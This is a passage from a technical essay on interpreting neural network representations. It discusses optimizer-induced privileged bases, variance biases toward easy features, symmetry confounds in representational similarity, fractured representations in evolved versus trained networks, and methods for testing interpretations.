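A researcher can record a trained network's activations exactly but has to infer what the network does with them. Researchers often infer that a neuron with a clear response has a meaning, that the largest components of a representation matter most, that similar geometry indicates similar computation, and that correct outputs indicate orderly internal representations. Whether these inferences hold depends largely on how the representation formed.

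### Neurons and privileged axes

A single neuron is natural to interpret only if something distinguishes its axis from the other directions in activation space. Such axes form a privileged basis. An activation function that acts on each neuron separately creates one, because the neurons can then be reordered and rescaled, but not mixed, without changing the function the network computes.

Transformers also have activations to which no such function is applied. Their residual stream is a list of numbers for each position in the text. Every attention head and feed-forward layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back through weight matrices. We can therefore rotate the stream, like the activations of a linear layer, and adjust these matrices so that the model's function stays the same, apart from details of the normalization layers. A single coordinate of the stream should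 then be no more likely to encode information than a random direction. This prediction fails in practice. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) provisionally attribute the failure to the Adam optimizer. They confidently ruled out layer normalization and the limited precision of computer arithmetic as causes.

Adam divides the gradient for each weight by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. On the first step, this changes every weight by about the learning rate $\eta$, whatever the size of its gradient. If two weights have the gradient (3, 1), SGD lowers them by $3\eta$ and $\eta$, while Adam lowers both by $\eta$. In coordinates rotated by 45°, the same gradient is (1.41, 2.83). Adam again lowers both coordinates by $\eta$, which lowers the first original weight by $1.41\eta$ and leaves the second unchanged. SGD takes the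 same step in either set of coordinates.

The follow-up post *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* explains that the same holds for whole training runs. If we rotate a network's parameter space, train the network and then undo the rotation, SGD produces the same model as it would have without the rotation, but Adam produces a different one.

An unusual coordinate in the residual stream may be a product of the optimizer and correspond to nothing in the task. A ReLU privileges the neuron axes, which makes them a good place to look for meaningful features, but superposition can still give one neuron several unrelated meanings. The evidence that a neuron represents a concept is much stronger if its responses match the concept better than those of random directions do, and if changing its activation changes the output as expected.

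### Features that take up more variance than others

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which activations vary most, and researchers often look at only the first few. Two theoretical results seem to justify this. In a minimum-norm linear network, each mode contributes to the hidden representation in proportion to its strength in the function the network computes. According to the CRH, activations vary most along the directions to which the loss is most sensitive.

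Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested the link between variance and importance with features that a network needs equally. They trained four-layer networks on lists of 32 binary inputs. One output had to report the value of a single input, the easy feature. Another had to report whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, the hard feature. The two features were statistically independent, and the remaining inputs were noise. To measure a feature's share of the variance, they predicted the activations $h$ from the feature's value $f$ with a linear regression. With the mean activation subtracted, the share is

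$$R^2_f=1-\frac{\mathbb E\lVert W_ff-h\rVert^2}{\mathbb E\lVert h\rVert^2}$$

Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to output two features, one easy and one hard. Both outputs became perfectly accurate on new inputs, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. When they kept only the first two principal components of one network's representation, its output for the easy feature was still perfect, while its output for the hard feature was at chance. The hard feature required at least four components. A plot of the first two would have suggested that the network only copied one input.

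Learning order explains part of this gap. Networks normally learn the easy feature first, and the gap narrowed when the researchers trained the network on the hard feature before adding the easy one. But the easy feature still dominated. The remaining difference is related to the many ways a network can compute a nonlinear feature. It can use intermediate results that vary a lot, and the regression does not attribute this variance to the feature.

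The XOR networks from the beginning make this concrete. The only thing they compute is XOR, and for the four possible inputs we can divide the variance of their hidden layers exactly:

| Network | First input | Second input | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-based | 45% | 45% | 9% |
| Sum-based, neuron 2 scaled by 10 | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| Difference-based | 33% | 33% | 33% |

In the sum-based network, the answer explains only 9% of the variance in the activations, and applying a scaling symmetry more than triples this share without changing the function. To account for intermediate results in computing the hard feature, Lampinen and colleagues predicted the activations from all possible patterns of that feature's inputs. By this measure, the gap between the easy and hard features remained large after ordinary training but vanished if the network had learned the hard feature first.

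Features present in 10% of the examples also accounted for less of the representation's variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, although the network output both without error. In transformers that output several features in sequence, the earlier ones tended to account for more of the variance near the output.

Networks don't always favor easy features. With dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, networks trained with Adam slightly favored the hard feature at moderate dropout rates. ResNets that classified the color, texture and shape of a single object devoted most variance to shape, even though they learned color first. They favored color and texture in a related task with three objects. According to *Representation biases* (2025), other researchers have observed similar biases in larger models trained on more natural data.

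### Two meanings of "important"

These findings don't directly contradict the CRH, because the CRH measures importance by the sensitivity of the loss. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a feature is important because one of the outputs depends on it.

In the same experiment, the researchers took the difference between the activations predicted with each feature present and with it absent, then added or subtracted multiples of this vector. This could flip the network's answer about either feature for every input. The other answer was affected only by extremely large changes along the hard feature's direction. Flipping the answer about the hard feature took a much smaller change, so the output was more sensitive along the direction with less variance. If the errors on the two outputs are of similar size, this is the opposite of what the CRH predicts.

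The minimum-norm result is easier to reconcile with the experiment, because some features cost more to produce than others. Suppose a feature reaches the last hidden layer with amplitude $a$, the outgoing weight is $b$, and the output requires $ab=1$. If producing the amplitude $a$ adds $ca^2$ to the squared weights of the earlier layers, the total cost is

$$ca^2+b^2,\qquad\text{which is smallest when }a^2=\frac1{\sqrt c}$$

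A feature that is 16 times as hard to produce should therefore have a quarter of the variance. In a linear network with whitened inputs, all features are equally hard to produce, so a feature's variance depends only on its strength in the function the network computes. In a nonlinear network, a simple feature can have more variance than a complex one even when the weights are as small as possible.

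This calculation does not explain why learning order has a lasting effect, because order would not matter if every run ended at the same optimum. The derivation of the CRH also has limits, since it assumes weight decay and a balance that many networks do not reach. Most plausibly, variance follows sensitivity in layers that have reached this balance, and elsewhere it also reflects the resources needed to compute a feature and the history of training. A researcher can check which case applies by measuring the gradients, but then has little reason to use variance as a substitute for them.

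The bias also affects methods that do not explicitly rank features by size. Lampinen and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders are trained to reconstruct activations with a small squared error, which favors capturing high-variance features first. They also trained new classifiers on the finished representation, using a label that both features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one.

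### When the inputs have a symmetry

Unequal variance also distorts comparisons between networks. In Lampinen and colleagues' tests, two networks that both computed sums of the hard kind were less similar to each other than either was to a network that computed only easy features. Networks with low measured similarity can therefore share a computation, as we would expect from the dissociation theorems. Those theorems allow a wide range of changes to the hidden layer, but *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that a much more restricted change, a symmetry of the inputs, can have the same effect.

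Their simplest example has four ReLU neurons that respond to points on a circle. Each responds most strongly at its preferred angle, and the preferred angles are 90° apart. The angle $\varphi$ of the first neuron is arbitrary. For two points on the circle at 0° and 90°, the inner product of the activations is $\sin\varphi\cos\varphi$:

| Angle $\varphi$ | Similarity of the two points |
|---|---|
| 0° | 0 |
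| 15° | 0.25 |
| 30° | 0.43 |
| 45° | 0.50 |

Each point activates a single neuron at 0° and two neurons equally at 45°. Subtracting the activations of two opposite neurons gives a coordinate of the point, so a weighted sum can recover the input perfectly for every $\varphi$. In Theiss and colleagues' terms, all four neurons are auxiliary, because the bends of opposite neurons cancel in the output.

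Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove a general version. Suppose the distribution of inputs, the task and the loss all respect a symmetry. If we shift all the neurons' responses by a symmetry transformation and adjust the readout to match, the expected loss stays exactly the same. The similarity matrix stays the same only if the transformation $g$ acts on the hidden layer as a rotation or reflection, that is, if some orthogonal matrix $O(g)$ satisfies

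$$h(g^{-1}x)=O(g)\,h(x)\quad\text{for all }x$$

Two sine waves a quarter of a cycle apart meet this condition, but ReLU neurons with localized responses generally do not.

More neurons make the problem smaller. If $n$ is a multiple of four and each neuron responds to half the circle, the cosine similarity of two points 90° apart can vary by $\frac2n\tan\frac\pi n$. This is 0.5 for four neurons, 0.10 for eight and 0.025 for sixteen. But training can undo the benefit. In one network with 15 hidden neurons, SGD noise aligned the neurons along just four directions, and the similarity matrix kept drifting during further training. In other runs, a penalty on the activations silenced all but four neurons.

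Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also trained 1,000 networks to reproduce 180 rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character. They estimated the angle $\varphi$ for each network from its neurons' responses. Among the networks with 15 active neurons, this angle was almost uncorrelated with the reconstruction error (0.03), but the CKA between two networks fell as the difference between their angles grew (a correlation of −0.91). A researcher who saw only the CKA scores could have concluded that the networks had learned different solutions.

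The result applies only to tasks that respect the symmetry. The angle can matter if upright images have a special meaning, as they do in many recognition tasks. In three pretrained image models, the similarity matrix for rotated images also depended on the starting angle, but Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth do not claim that the shifted representations are functionally equivalent. Correcting for the effect requires knowing the symmetry, and researchers may not know all the relevant symmetries for natural stimuli.

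### One skull, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that we cannot assume a network with perfect outputs has captured the regularities of its task. The paper studies small networks that receive the coordinates of a pixel and return its color. The resulting picture shows the network's output for every possible input, and each hidden neuron can be displayed in the same way.

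One of the networks draws a nearly symmetric skull. It comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose their favorites among 15 images and the site generated mutated versions of the networks that drew them. The networks started small and grew over the generations. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into an equivalent one with ordinary layers, replaced its weights with random ones and trained it to reproduce the image with gradient descent for 100,000 steps. The trained network drew what looked like the same skull.

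The two networks had little in common internally. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate neurons corresponded to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden layers contained irregular patterns, and the symmetry appeared only at the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could open the mouth or close one eye, whereas changing weights in the trained network distorted the picture in ways that had no recognizable meaning. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's kind of organization a fractured entangled representation, fractured because the network stores one regularity in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because properties that should be independent affect one another.

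They found the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple, and ReLU networks were just as disorganized. They also checked whether the order might be hidden in rotated coordinates. Principal components of the trained skull network looked slightly more organized, but changing weights along random directions still produced meaningless distortions.

The examples are convincing evidence that a network's output does not determine how orderly its hidden layers are. They are weaker evidence that gradient descent causes the disorder. The trained network was fitted to a single image, so nothing in its training rewarded the ability to produce other skulls. The Picbreeder network came from many generations of visitors choosing among mutated networks. That process favors networks whose images stay attractive when the weights change, and gradient descent on a fixed image does not.

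Kumar and colleagues suspect the order of discovery matters most. Symmetry appeared among the skull's ancestors long before anything resembling a face, and later images built on it. They cite an earlier experiment in which the same evolutionary algorithm was given Picbreeder images as targets and produced networks with many more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that the lack of a fixed goal mattered more than the algorithm, although larger networks are only indirect evidence of fracture.

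*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) repeated Picbreeder with vision-language models in place of the human visitors. (Kumar is an author of both papers.) The researchers took a network that drew a rougher skull and varied each of its weights by up to 1 in either direction. Even the weights with the largest effects changed the picture fairly smoothly, and most of the resulting pictures still resembled skulls. No weight clearly controlled the mouth or the eyes. Evolution can therefore produce a fairly robust network without human judgment. But Earle and colleagues point out that their network also grew through evolution, and that it draws a different skull from the one that gradient descent had reproduced. A better test would evolve networks toward a fixed skull and train others with random changes to their weights, then compare the hidden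 layers of both.

It is also unclear how far the findings from the skull apply to large models. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts but failed all three times with chickens, ducks and geese. They take this as a sign of separate mechanisms for the same operation. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but its outputs alone cannot show whether it acquired one general mechanism for addition or learned more special cases. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that more data or a different architecture could reduce fracture, but they expect it to persist where data are scarce. They did not test the hidden layers of any language model.

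### Interventions, repeated runs and checkpoints

A snapshot of one network's activations is weak evidence of what the network computes, even if a probe reads a feature from it with high accuracy. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiment, a linear probe recovered the easy feature with at least 98% accuracy from the last hidden layer of an untrained network, because the random weights had passed the information along. Probes can also fail in a new context when a concept's direction changes, as the formula for probe errors predicts.

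Interventions test whether a representation affects a network's behavior. If changing activations along one direction flips one answer and leaves the others unchanged, that direction is sufficient to control that answer. The network may also compute the answer in other ways, and a large change can push activations to values that never occur naturally. The evidence that the network uses the direction is stronger if the change keeps activations within their normal range and if removing the direction also disrupts the answer.

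Repeated training runs let researchers separate what the task requires from what happened by chance. The 1,000 networks trained on the rotated character differed a great deal in geometry despite sharing a task and training procedure. Researchers need to know how much two runs of the same architecture differ before they attribute a difference between two architectures to the architectures themselves. They can also change one cause at a time across runs, as Lampinen and colleagues did with the order of learning.

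Checkpoints can reveal causes that are not obvious from the final network. The variance of the easy feature kept growing long after the network had fully learned it, and grew fastest when performance on the hard feature was improving fastest. Its final variance therefore did not depend only on how much was needed for an accurate answer. Crosscoders trained on language model checkpoints likewise revealed features whose roles changed while accuracy stayed the same.

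### How complete an account is realistic?

Combining these methods for every feature of a large model would be an enormous task. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had largely moved away from its long-term goal of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey also cites new demands as a reason for the change. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitoring them increasingly requires looking at their activations, and incidents of unwanted behavior need to be investigated to find their causes. A year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar shift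 from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems.

Simon and colleagues are more optimistic, but about a different kind of understanding: a mathematical theory that predicts coarse statistics of training, hidden representations and performance. They argue that such a theory is emerging and call it "learning mechanics". They compare it to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect the two fields to support each other. Their evidence includes exactly solvable models such as deep linear networks, simplifying limits, and regularities that recur across many networks. Some of this evidence is weaker than the comparison with physics suggests. For example, they list the neural feature ansatz among the simple empirical laws, but Boix-Adsera and colleagues found a dataset on which it fails almost completely.

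The two positions are compatible, because neither is meant to describe an individual model fully. Simon and colleagues say they want a theory that leaves out detail. Such a theory could eventually predict how much of the variance in a network's representation a feature will account for, given the feature's complexity, its frequency and the training procedure. Researchers could then correct for this bias before they interpret a principal component or a similarity score. They would still have to examine and alter a particular model to find out which direction encodes a given concept and whether the model uses that direction.
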